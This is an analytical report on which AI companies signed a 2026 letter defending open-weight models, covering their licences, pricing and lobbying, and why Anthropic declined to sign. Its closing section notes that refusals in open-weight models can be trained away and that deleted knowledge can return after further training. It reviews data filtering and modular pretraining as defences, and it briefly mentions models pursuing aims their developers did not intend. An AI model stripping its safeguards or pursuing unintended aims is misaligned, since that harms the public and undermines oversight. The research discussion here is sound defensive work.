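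Meta launched its next major release, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It was the company's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would also include new open models. A Meta spokesperson told VentureBeat that the existing Llama models would stay available, but did not say whether there would be new Llama models.

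On 9 July, fifteen days before the letter, Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers at $4.25 per million output tokens. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had never before charged businesses for access to one of its models. Selling access was now a small business for Meta, which weakened the main financial reason Zuckerberg had given in 2024 for openness.

### Did any of the first 25 sell a closed frontier model?

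Tom's Hardware claimed that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. That was doubtful even before OpenAI signed, because Microsoft was selling OpenAI's closed models through Azure. Tom's Hardware may have meant only models that the signatories had built themselves, in which case whether the claim was true depends on Meta.

Muse Spark 1.1 was closed and on sale, but it is less clear whether it was a frontier model. In April, The Decoder called the first Muse Spark a frontier model, citing independent tests that showed it closing the gap with the leading developers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced major gains in coding and in tool and computer use. In July, however, Fortune (2026) was still describing Meta's efforts to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

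Zuckerberg's own price comparison also suggests that Muse Spark was a little behind. He put its price at about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. If he meant output tokens, those models cost about $17 per million, roughly a third of the price of Anthropic's Fable 5, so he was probably not comparing Muse Spark with the best model on the market.

The claim can therefore be true of Meta only if "frontier" is defined strictly. Even then it is a poor guide to Meta's interests, because a company selling a closed model just behind the best has much the same reason to worry about free competitors as the company selling the best one. Kimi K3, one such competitor, came out a week after Meta started charging for its model.

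Tom's Hardware also wrote that all the model developers on the list already published weights. This was true of Meta, but its newest Llama models were fifteen months old.

### What Meta opened and what it kept

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August, seventeen days after the letter, with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) describes the release and an accompanying essay of about 6,500 words, in which Zuckerberg criticised American restrictions that he thought helped foreign developers. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has none of the limits on large companies and Europeans that Meta had put on Llama.

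Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) overstated this release by describing Glimmer as nearly identical to Muse Spark, and misleadingly reported that Spark itself would stay closed. Hugging Face (2026) explained that Meta had distilled Glimmer from Muse into a model of 30 billion parameters, about one twenty-seventh the size of the version of Muse Spark that Meta later published. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks.

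Those few weeks became more than nine. In the meantime, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, which its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). On 12 October it launched a larger model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented this model as part of the company's most capable series yet, and Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported Meta's claim that the new family could compete at the frontier. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open.

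By then Meta was selling two better models, so it gave up less than it would have in August. Muse Spark Open was still a substantial release, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that in Meta's own results it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, against 31.1 for Thinking Machines' Inkling. Kimi K3 was still ahead in coding, scoring 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 against Muse Spark Open's 76.4.

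The release also supports the letter's argument about control, because a business can run Muse Spark Open on its own machines more easily than K3. Meta ran it on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with about a terabyte of combined memory, enough to hold the weights, which take up 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The two machines are expensive for one person, but many hospitals and law firms could afford them.

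Riley reports that the licence for Muse Spark Open lets developers adapt the model and build it into their own software for free, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to it. The licences for K3 and Ergo have the same threshold. Products built on Muse Spark Open must carry a label with the model's name.

Meta also bars military and critical infrastructure uses. This is in some tension with the letter, which cites the US military's reliance on open-source software to support its case. Palantir, a large defence contractor, was another of the first 25 signatories. The ban may be less strict in practice, since Meta made an exception to similar Llama terms in November 2024 for American defence agencies and their contractors.

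Muse Wonder remains closed. Wang cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Citing security does not contradict the letter Meta had signed, which presented openness as a path to safety, but it means that Meta accepts, at least for its own best model, an argument that closed developers also use.

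None of this shows that the letter changed Meta's plans. Zuckerberg had already promised in April that there would be open Muse models, and Meta must have started work on Glimmer before July. The better evidence of a change in plans is that Meta, for the first time, opened a large model it had been charging for.

Meta still competes for paying customers. In November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) promoted its smallest Muse model as matching the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. For Muse Spark 1.3, Meta charges $0.20 per million output tokens if it may use the customer's data to improve its products, and the usual $4.25 if it may not. Satya Nadella had complained that businesses pay for closed models twice, with money and with their knowledge. This discount of about 95% gives some idea of what that knowledge can be worth.

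### IBM

IBM kept its first Granite models closed in 2023, released the weights of a set of programming models in May 2024, and has since published its main Granite language models under Apache 2.0. The license lets a competitor modify those models and sell the result without paying IBM.

IBM's Granite models are small. The largest in the Granite 4.0 release of October 2025 has 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 is almost ninety times as big. IBM designed the Granite models for routine office work, such as summarising documents, pulling figures out of forms and passing requests to other software. The letter's signatories thought frontier models were unnecessary for these jobs.

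IBM lets companies download and run its Granite models for free. It makes money from watsonx, a platform for running and monitoring AI models, and from consulting and the software of its subsidiary Red Hat. IBM has offered to cover customers who use Granite through watsonx against claims that Granite's output infringes copyright, a protection that a bank's lawyers may value more than the model itself.

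Red Hat built its business the same way, by charging for tested and supported versions of software that anyone could get for free. IBM bought Red Hat for about $34 billion in 2019, so it had good reason to believe that a company can give away code and still make money.

IBM had also argued for openness long before Kimi K3. In May 2023 its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, asked the US Senate to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology. Her position is similar to the letter's request for protections tied to demonstrated harms. That December, IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes openness in AI.

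IBM's signature matches its practice and its testimony, but it is not very informative, because almost anyone who knew the company would have expected it to sign. IBM also has no frontier model, so its record doesn't show whether it would publish one.

### Cohere

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells AI to businesses and governments. It published the weights of Command R and Command R+ in spring 2024 and those of the larger Command A in March 2025, all under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use.

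An insurer that wants a model to sort its claims can download Command A's public weights and examine the model, and a university can publish a study of its mistakes. But the insurer needs a contract with Cohere before it can use the model on real claims. It also can't turn to a cheaper host instead, because the host would be using the model commercially too.

This arrangement suits what Cohere sells. Many of its customers are banks and public bodies that don't want their data to leave their own computers, so Cohere installs models on machines they control. These customers get much of the control promised in the letter through a contract that Cohere could offer even if it released no weights. Cohere also keeps some products closed, including Embed and Rerank, which help companies search their own documents.

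Cohere's interest in the letter's main request is therefore mixed. A ban on Chinese models would remove some of its free competitors, since an insurer that must pay to use Command A may use many of Alibaba's Qwen models for nothing. Under a general restriction on open weights, Cohere would lose the researchers and engineers who get to know its models by downloading them, but it could still sell private installations. Cohere had less commercial reason to oppose a ban than IBM or Mistral did, so its quick signature may reflect some conviction. It may equally have wanted to appear beside Nvidia and Microsoft on a list it could join without giving anything up.

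### Mistral

Mistral, a French company, has used several kinds of licence. On 24 July 2024, exactly two years before the letter, it released Mistral Large 2 on terms much like Cohere's. Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2* that the licence allowed only research and other non-commercial use, and that businesses could use the model through Mistral's paid service. He described it as "not as open as Llama 3.1", which Meta had released the day before.

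By the time of the letter, Mistral was releasing models on more generous terms. In December 2025 it released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, including the base version, which is more useful to developers doing their own training. The model has 675 billion parameters, according to Mistral (2025). Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and it entered the LMArena ranking sixth among open models. In March 2026 Mistral also released Small 4 under Apache 2.0, combining the skills of its separate models for reasoning, images and programming (Mistral, 2026).

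Mistral has kept other models closed. In May 2025, for example, it launched Medium 3 for paying customers only, while giving away smaller models. A developer can use free models to attract users and charge those who need something better. That makes Large 3 more notable, because Mistral gave away a bigger model than the ones it was selling.

Mistral kept publishing after the letter, releasing Shieldstral in August, which it describes as an open-weight safety classifier with 3 billion parameters. A business that wants a filter can run Shieldstral on its own machines, but nobody who downloads a model has to use it.

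Mistral's Large 4 followed in October, with open weights and a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for the version it hosts, about half of Meta's price for Muse Spark and a seventh of Moonshot's July price for K3. Mistral claims that Large 4 is the best open model in cybersecurity, finance and manufacturing. If the cybersecurity claim is right, the release helps attackers as well as defenders.

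Mistral marked Large 3 as deprecated on 31 October and told customers to use Large 4 for new work. Companies that had built software on Large 3 through Mistral's paid service then had to plan a move to another model, while those that had downloaded it could keep using it indefinitely. This difference illustrates the letter's argument about control.

Mistral is also starting to resemble the companies that sell computing. In August, less than three weeks after signing the letter on American leadership, it announced new European data-centre capacity and promised to help Europe "control its AI future". Customers pay Mistral to run open models on its computers, even when the models themselves are free. Mistral still depends on its own models far more than Microsoft or Amazon depends on theirs.

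### Four records compared

The models in this table are major releases from before the letter. The Cohere and IBM entries describe their 2025 models.

| Company | On the list | Major open model | Licence | Major closed model | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24 July | Llama 4 | Meta's own, with limits on the largest companies and on Europeans | Muse Spark 1.1 | Opened Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.2; kept Muse Wonder closed |
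| IBM | 24 July | Granite 4.0 | Apache 2.0 | No comparable model | Not established |
| Cohere | By 25 July | Command A | Non-commercial | Embed and Rerank | Not established |
| Mistral | 24 July | Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Medium 3 | Opened Large 4 |

Mistral's record best supports its signature. The company depends on selling models, yet it has twice released the weights of a very large model that competitors would otherwise have had to pay to use. IBM's licences have been at least as permissive, but IBM risks less because its models are small and most of its income comes from elsewhere.

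The letter defends the freedom to release open weights, which Meta and Cohere use only in part. If the government had banned new open-weight releases the day after the letter appeared, Meta could still have sold Muse Spark and Cohere could still have installed models for paying customers. But IBM would have had to start restricting a product it gave away, and Mistral would have lost its main way of standing out from larger American rivals in the US market.

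## OpenAI, Google and SpaceX: sellers of closed models that signed late

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had all published model weights before the letter, but each kept its best models closed and stood to lose customers to free ones. OpenAI's signature seemed the strangest of the three because Axios had reported, two days before the letter came out, that the company was helping to argue against open models in Washington.

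### What OpenAI said before it signed

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, published on 22 July, reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson took a milder position in the same article. Over the next two days, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke in favour of wide access to models.

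| Date | Speaker | Position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | OpenAI's spokesperson | Chinese advances are "not an argument against openness", but the US needs a national framework | Axios |
| 23 July | Brockman | "having more models is a good thing" | Forlini |
| 24 July | Altman | The US should win in both open and proprietary models; he welcomed Huang's post | 华尔街见闻 |

The Axios headline was stronger than the evidence in the article, which quotes nobody at OpenAI saying that open weights are too dangerous to publish. The argument that developers lose control of released weights comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, while OpenAI warns about distillation and calls for federal rules. OpenAI may have gone further in private, since the New York Times later reported that it was pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, though that doesn't necessarily mean it opposed open models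 in general.

Brockman and Altman did not rule out that position. When reporters pressed Brockman about a ban on Chinese models, he repeated that OpenAI believed in "access", and Forlini noted that he did not directly oppose a ban. Altman hoped that America would win with both kinds of model, which leaves largely open what should happen to China's.

OpenAI had been more specific in its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, where it suggested that countries wanting the easiest access to American AI chips should ban Chinese-made models that threatened privacy or security. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the letter unless "open models" means only American ones.

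### Whether OpenAI contradicted itself

Most of the letter's requests posed no difficulty for OpenAI. The company said nothing that week that conflicted with giving start-ups more computing power or investing in shared datasets.

The passage on distillation suited OpenAI too, because it could accept the technique in general and still want the government to punish Moonshot. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could restrict even models whose developers had copied nobody. If officials assumed that any strong Chinese model was a copy, for instance, its developer would have to prove that it wasn't. The signatories ask for targeted remedies to avoid this, but OpenAI has not said how far the punishment should reach.

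OpenAI's national framework could conflict with the request to avoid premature restrictions. The spokesperson wanted the US to be able to "evaluate new models quickly" and manage their risks, but the company had not explained how. A test that only informs the public would restrict nobody, but one that a model must pass before release could be much harder on open developers than on closed ones. If a closed developer's model turns out to be good at hacking, the company can add a filter and sell the model to a few vetted customers while it works on the problem. An open developer can't publish weights to vetted customers only, so a rule that merely delayed the closed model would effectively ban an open model with the same abilities.

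The signatories' reasoning is more awkward for OpenAI than their requests. They warn against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", and OpenAI is one of those providers. They also want protections tied to demonstrated harms, while OpenAI wanted the government to evaluate models early. Signing did not, however, oblige OpenAI to change anything it sold.

Some of the apparent agreement comes from the word "access". The signatories mean that people can download a model and change it, whereas OpenAI can offer access through an account. On 29 July, five days after the letter, OpenAI promised 100,000 academic researchers free use of ChatGPT's most advanced models. The offer is generous, and many researchers would learn more from a frontier model they can only query than from a weaker one they can download. But a ChatGPT account doesn't give researchers the freedom to modify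 and study a model that open models do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing Chinese open models would be a big problem for research because of that freedom.

### OpenAI's open models

When asked on Reddit in early 2025 about releasing weights, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". In the same reply, which Willison reproduced, he said that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new strategy was not its highest priority.

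That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Altman said the aim was to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible", according to Fortune (2025). The larger of its two versions has 117 billion parameters (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025), about one twenty-fourth as many as Kimi K3. OpenAI kept the training data private but chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which does not stop other companies from training new models on gpt-oss's answers.

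Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model. The company's safety tests help explain why it released the weights of gpt-oss but not those of GPT-5. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, since an outsider with the weights could do the same. They reported that even then the model did not reach the risk level the company calls High. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risks.

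A less flattering motive appears in an email Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Willison (2026) quoted it on 20 July, four days before the letter. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

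A start-up that hopes to sell a GPT-3-level model has no business plan once an equally good model is free, and its investors know that. OpenAI would lose little by releasing such a model as long as it was selling something better. Because a developer can publish an older or smaller model to protect its closed business, such releases are weak evidence of commitment to open weights.

The email doesn't show that this was why OpenAI released gpt-oss almost three years later. By then DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had published strong models, so OpenAI could no longer keep rivals out by releasing one first. But the email is a reason not to take the talk of access entirely at face value, especially as Altman was writing privately to his own board.

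In October 2025, OpenAI also released the weights of gpt-oss versions that sort content according to a policy the user writes. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026, which covers the months after it signed the letter, includes GPT-6 Astra, several cheaper GPT-6 models and an image generator, but no open-weight model. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* reported tests of the company's new chip using gpt-oss-120b, which was by then a year old.

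OpenAI's best models have also become harder to publish under its own rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, and the company could not enforce many of them if others ran the model on their own computers. In practice, OpenAI treats its strongest models much as Anthropic does, although Anthropic did not sign the letter.

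### Google between Gemma, Gemini and the cloud

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained the company's support by writing that he was "very happy to support this on behalf of Google", which had "long benefited from open source", according to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026). He pointed to Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

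Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024 (Kahn, 2024, *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*), well before OpenAI returned to open weights, and has kept adding to the family. When he endorsed Huang's post on 25 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Gemma models had been downloaded more than 300 million times. That figure overstates the number of users, because one developer may download several versions and automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. Even so, it indicates that Google's open programme is much larger than OpenAI's.

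Google released the early Gemma models under its own terms, which included a list of prohibited uses. More recently, Traders Union's *Sundar Pichai* reported that Pichai had announced model weights under Apache 2.0 and had earlier promoted Gemma 4 12B, which runs on a laptop.

Google's most capable models, called Gemini, are closed. SmarterX estimated that Google typically waits 12 to 18 months before opening a former frontier model. Google has not been releasing old Gemini models, and its open models, called Gemma, are a separate family, so the estimate is best read as meaning that Gemma is about as capable as Gemini was 12 to 18 months earlier. If so, a business that wants Google's current best must pay for it, while one that needs only last year's standard may find a free model good enough. Gemma probably takes some sales from Google's cheaper Gemini models, but it doesn't compete with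 the most valuable ones.

Google also sells computing, so it shares some of Microsoft's and Amazon's reasons to favour cheap models. On 22 July, two days before the letter, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year on strong demand for AI infrastructure and services, while revenue from search and related products had grown 17%. Google's cloud also serves competitors, including OpenAI. Samaa TV reported that Pichai called Google Cloud "an open platform" when he discussed the OpenAI deal in 2025. A customer who leaves Gemini for an open model may therefore still buy computing from Google.

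Google's investment in Anthropic gave it a reason not to sign. By 2025 Google had put more than $3 billion into the company and owned about 14% of it, and that October Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. If open models took customers from Anthropic, Google could lose both as a shareholder and as a supplier. This may explain Google's caution on the first day, but it still signed, as Amazon did two or three days later.

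Google's policy proposals are better evidence of its position. On 14 July, before K3 appeared, Hassabis proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that would test models before release. The industry would pay for the work and the federal government would oversee it. The reviews would start as voluntary and could later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Hassabis kept to this view when he backed Huang's post eleven days later. Benzinga's *Demis Hassabis Backs Jensen Huang's AI Vision* (2026) reported that he wanted responsible standards for both open and proprietary systems.

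Hassabis was asking for more than the signatories were, and more than Washington later adopted, since the White House's August plan left out open models. As with OpenAI's framework, a binding test could stop an open release that a closed developer would only have to delay. Google could cope with such a rule because it can afford the testing and its Gemma models are small enough that they would probably pass. A start-up with one large open model would face a greater risk. Google's signature is consistent with its record on small models, but it does not mean that Google thinks anyone should be free to release a frontier model untested.

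### SpaceX and the Grok weights

Musk was the most enthusiastic of the three chief executives and has the least consistent record. He endorsed Huang's post before SpaceX had signed, and he also shared Mark Zuckerberg's message about the letter, adding "Overwhelming support for open source", according to Benzinga.

xAI, the part of SpaceX that develops the Grok models, published its first weights in March 2024. Grok-1 was large for its time, with 314 billion parameters, but the company released only the raw model from the end of its initial training the previous October. As Teslarati reported, nobody had tuned it for conversation or any other use. An engineer could study it or train it further, but a business that wanted a working assistant would have had a lot left to do.

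The second release came in August 2025 with a stronger promise. *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (Dey, 2025) reports that Musk announced Grok 2.5 was now open and Grok 3 would follow in about six months. The released files are named Grok 2. They were free for research and non-commercial use, while businesses had to follow xAI's guidelines. By then xAI was selling Grok 4, which was two generations newer.

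The licence also forbids using Grok 2 to develop or train other large AI models, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* noted. SpaceX later signed a letter that defends distillation. The licence is narrowly compatible with the letter, because the signatories accept "commercial frameworks" for protecting models, and a licence is one. But a start-up that did with Grok 2 what Thinking Machines did with Kimi would break xAI's terms. OpenAI, which complains about distillation of its closed models, set no such condition on gpt-oss.

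Grok 3's weights were due around February 2026. Musk repeated the plan to release them that month, according to TechBriefly (2026). *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, pointed out that they were still not out a year after the original promise. Publishing them would have backed up SpaceX's signature with little sacrifice, since Grok 3 dates from February 2025 and the company had since replaced it several times.

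SpaceX's newest model at the time of the letter was Grok 4.5, launched on 8 July. Mitchell reported that Musk advertised it as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper. Less than three weeks after the letter appeared, the company released another flagship, Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). SpaceX did not release the overdue Grok 3 weights with either model.

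Programmers had discovered that Grok Build, SpaceX's coding tool, could upload whole folders from their computers to the company's storage, including passwords and private documents in one user's case. The company disabled the feature and published the tool's entire code on 15 July, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. This was a sensible response, because anyone can now check which files the tool sends. But the company published only the program that connects users to Grok and kept the model on its own servers.

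SpaceX's business gives it other reasons to support open models. Banks (2026) argued that SpaceXAI gets paid whichever lab wins because other companies rent what it owns, which puts it partly in the same position as Amazon or Microsoft. SpaceX was also buying Cursor for $60 billion, and a ban on Chinese models could have hurt Cursor because it used Kimi. The purchase closed in August, after the list of signatories had closed. The pending purchase may partly explain why Cursor's name is missing, though Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub both signed.

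### What they told Washington after the letter

Altman went to Washington in the week after OpenAI signed. According to Axios, he mainly talked to the administration about Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, but he also talked to the White House about building tools that would let the government slow AI development in an emergency. He wanted the government, rather than any single company, to hold those tools and make the decisions. On Capitol Hill he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' appeal of 28 July.

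Axios described Altman as trying to occupy "both sides of the divide". The two positions are compatible if OpenAI favours open weights below some level of capability and government control above it. But a brake would not work on models whose weights are already public. Altman does not seem to have said publicly what that capability level would be.

OpenAI also continued to complain about distillation, and accused Moonshot by name on 30 September. This is close to what it was saying on 22 July, so signing the letter does not appear to have softened its position on Chinese competitors.

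The best evidence of Google's position is the New York Times account, which says Google executives were among those who privately lobbied against a ban on Chinese models. That would be stronger evidence than Pichai's post, because a company uses up some of its influence when it argues against a policy officials are considering. The account doesn't explain how Google reconciled this lobbying with Hassabis's proposal for testing. There is less evidence of SpaceX's position, and it consists largely of Musk's emphatic public posts on X. No submission or testimony from the company on open weights has come to light.

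### Explanations for signing late

None of the three companies appears to have explained why its name was missing on the first day. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI and Google had stayed away for the same reason as Anthropic and then "changed their minds over a weekend". It offered no evidence of this, and OpenAI's public record suggests otherwise, since Brockman and Altman had spoken favourably about open models before the company signed. Musk had also spoken favourably about them before SpaceX signed. Google had been publishing its open-weight Gemma models for more than two years.

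The best-supported reason for signing is that the three companies agreed with the letter's requests, though not necessarily with the rest of the text. All three had published open weights and could accept the requests without changing a product. That doesn't explain the delay, though, since the text was the same on Friday as on Sunday.

Public pressure could explain the late signatures. Reporters named OpenAI and Google as absentees within hours, and neither company would have wanted to be grouped with Anthropic as an opponent of openness. But the order of events is poor evidence for this, because the press noticed the absences so quickly that almost any late signature would have followed critical coverage, whatever its cause. OpenAI took less than seventeen hours to sign, which is quick for a company changing its policy under pressure but not especially quick for one that already agreed.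 If pressure did matter, the signatures are weaker evidence that the companies agreed with the letter, as the earlier example with invented probabilities showed.

华尔街见闻 guessed on the first day that OpenAI had stayed off the list for commercial reasons, since its position did not fundamentally differ from the signatories'. OpenAI signed within hours, which supports the claim about its position but weakens the commercial explanation, because its commercial interests had not changed between Friday and Saturday.

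More evidence supports fear of government control as a motive, at least for OpenAI. Forlini suggested that Brockman may have worried about officials dictating which models companies could offer. That worry would have been reasonable. In June the administration had asked OpenAI to hold back the wide release of its newest model, and the company launched it on 9 July after a federal review, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. The government's order had taken Fable off the market that same month. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, argued on 12 July that the threat to open models was more serious than before because the government was already acting against closed ones.

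Even so, this is Forlini's interpretation, and Brockman did not say it. It also needs qualifying, because OpenAI was asking for a national framework and Altman wanted the government to hold an emergency brake. The company seems to have objected to sudden, unpredictable control but been willing to accept rules it could plan for. The same week, it endorsed a Massachusetts bill on frontier safety that was weaker than the version Anthropic supported, which required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. A preference for light, predictable rules would help explain why OpenAI signed the letter, but not why it signed late, since the letter would have been attractive for the same reason on the first day. Nothing comparable has emerged about Google's or SpaceX's motives.

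Slow approval or a late invitation may explain why the companies signed late. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the timing best for OpenAI and SpaceX, whose chief executives had spoken up before their companies signed. SpaceX had recently gone public and OpenAI was preparing to, so both had more reason to check what they were signing.

Of the three companies, Google most plausibly signed under pressure. Its name appeared about a day after OpenAI's, and no Google executive seems to have commented on the letter before 25 July, when Google's absence was already in the news. But Pichai's stated reason, that Google had long benefited from open source, was just as true on the first day, and a large company with a stake in Anthropic may have needed the extra day to agree on an answer.

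## Why Anthropic did not sign

By Monday 27 July, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, and Anthropic was the only one of the three leading closed developers that had not. That day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a post on its website. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that he agreed with much of the letter, but he rejected two of its arguments about safety.

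Amodei did not say whether the organisers had asked Anthropic to sign, or that these two arguments were why it did not. The arguments are still the best explanation on record. When Axios asked Anthropic for comment that week, the company pointed to the post.

### Two fears and three measures

Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good", because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers and cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. A small model that summarises documents clearly fits that description, but Amodei wanted tests to determine whether one as strong as Kimi K3 has dangerous abilities.

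His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He named the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat but not the only one. This fear has little to do with open weights. He argued that the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

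He is also afraid, though less so, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights can add to these risks, since developers can't easily guard or monitor a published model and can't withdraw it.

A ban on American companies using Chinese models would help with neither problem. The Chinese army would still have its model, and legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal.

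Amodei asked for other measures instead, first that the US stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He bases this on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. He argues that if China can't make enough advanced chips, its developers can't overtake American ones without American hardware. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* noted that critics say cutting off sales mainly helps China's own chip industry grow.

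Amodei also wanted the government to act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. In June, Anthropic had complained to the Senate Banking Committee about distillation by Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026), which misdates his post to Sunday, puts that campaign at 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. That is nearly twice the number Anthropic had attributed in February to three other Chinese companies combined.

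Finally, he asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described these measures as regulating the chokepoints that determine how powerful open models can become. That seems fair, because although Amodei opposed a ban, his measures would probably leave some Chinese open models weaker and might keep others from being released.

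### What he accepted and rejected in the letter

| Argument in the letter | Amodei's response |
|---|---|
| Open weights expand access to AI | Agrees |
| They strengthen competition | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| They give customers greater control | Agrees |
| Unlawful extraction calls for targeted legal and commercial remedies | Agrees |
| Many researchers can examine open models and develop safeguards | Rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
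| Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers |

The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. In the text that Nvidia published, the signatories write that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. They argue that defenders need access to capable models, but they don't claim that defenders always gain more from it than attackers do, so Amodei was rejecting stronger claims than they had made. They still disagree, because he thought the opposite "at least as likely", and if he is right, broad access to the most capable models could do more harm than good.

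Amodei did not discuss the requests for computing power and shared datasets, or the warning against "premature restrictions on open models". His own proposal for mandatory testing might well be one of the restrictions some signatories had in mind. Signing would also have put Anthropic beside Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes the chip controls that Amodei lists first. Amodei didn't mention this, but it may have been another reason not to sign.

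### Whether open weights make safeguards easier to develop

The main difficulty is that dangerous and useful knowledge share the same weights. A model that has learned biology from textbooks and papers may also have learned things that would help someone make a weapon. Developers usually train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Deleting the knowledge afterwards often fails too. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) notes that ordinary further training can bring deleted knowledge back, even when the new training data is unrelated to the dangerous subject.

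Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding safeguards later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered data, then tried to teach them the missing subject with up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the initial training, and filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, so filtering offers less protection against a person who already has the right documents.

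Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate users need. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may want virology that a developer would rather not give to everyone. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding separate modules to a model during training and updating only those modules when the model learns from sensitive material. The developer can then switch a module off, which largely removes the related ability. This is the research Amodei cited as promising, and Anthropic worked on it with the company AE Studio.

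Roland and colleagues tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, and studied how it scaled in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its results closely matched those of data filtering. As the models grew, filtering removed more of the targeted abilities, compared with unfiltered models, but still little of their other abilities. This scaling result is encouraging, because a method that worked only on tiny models would be of little use.

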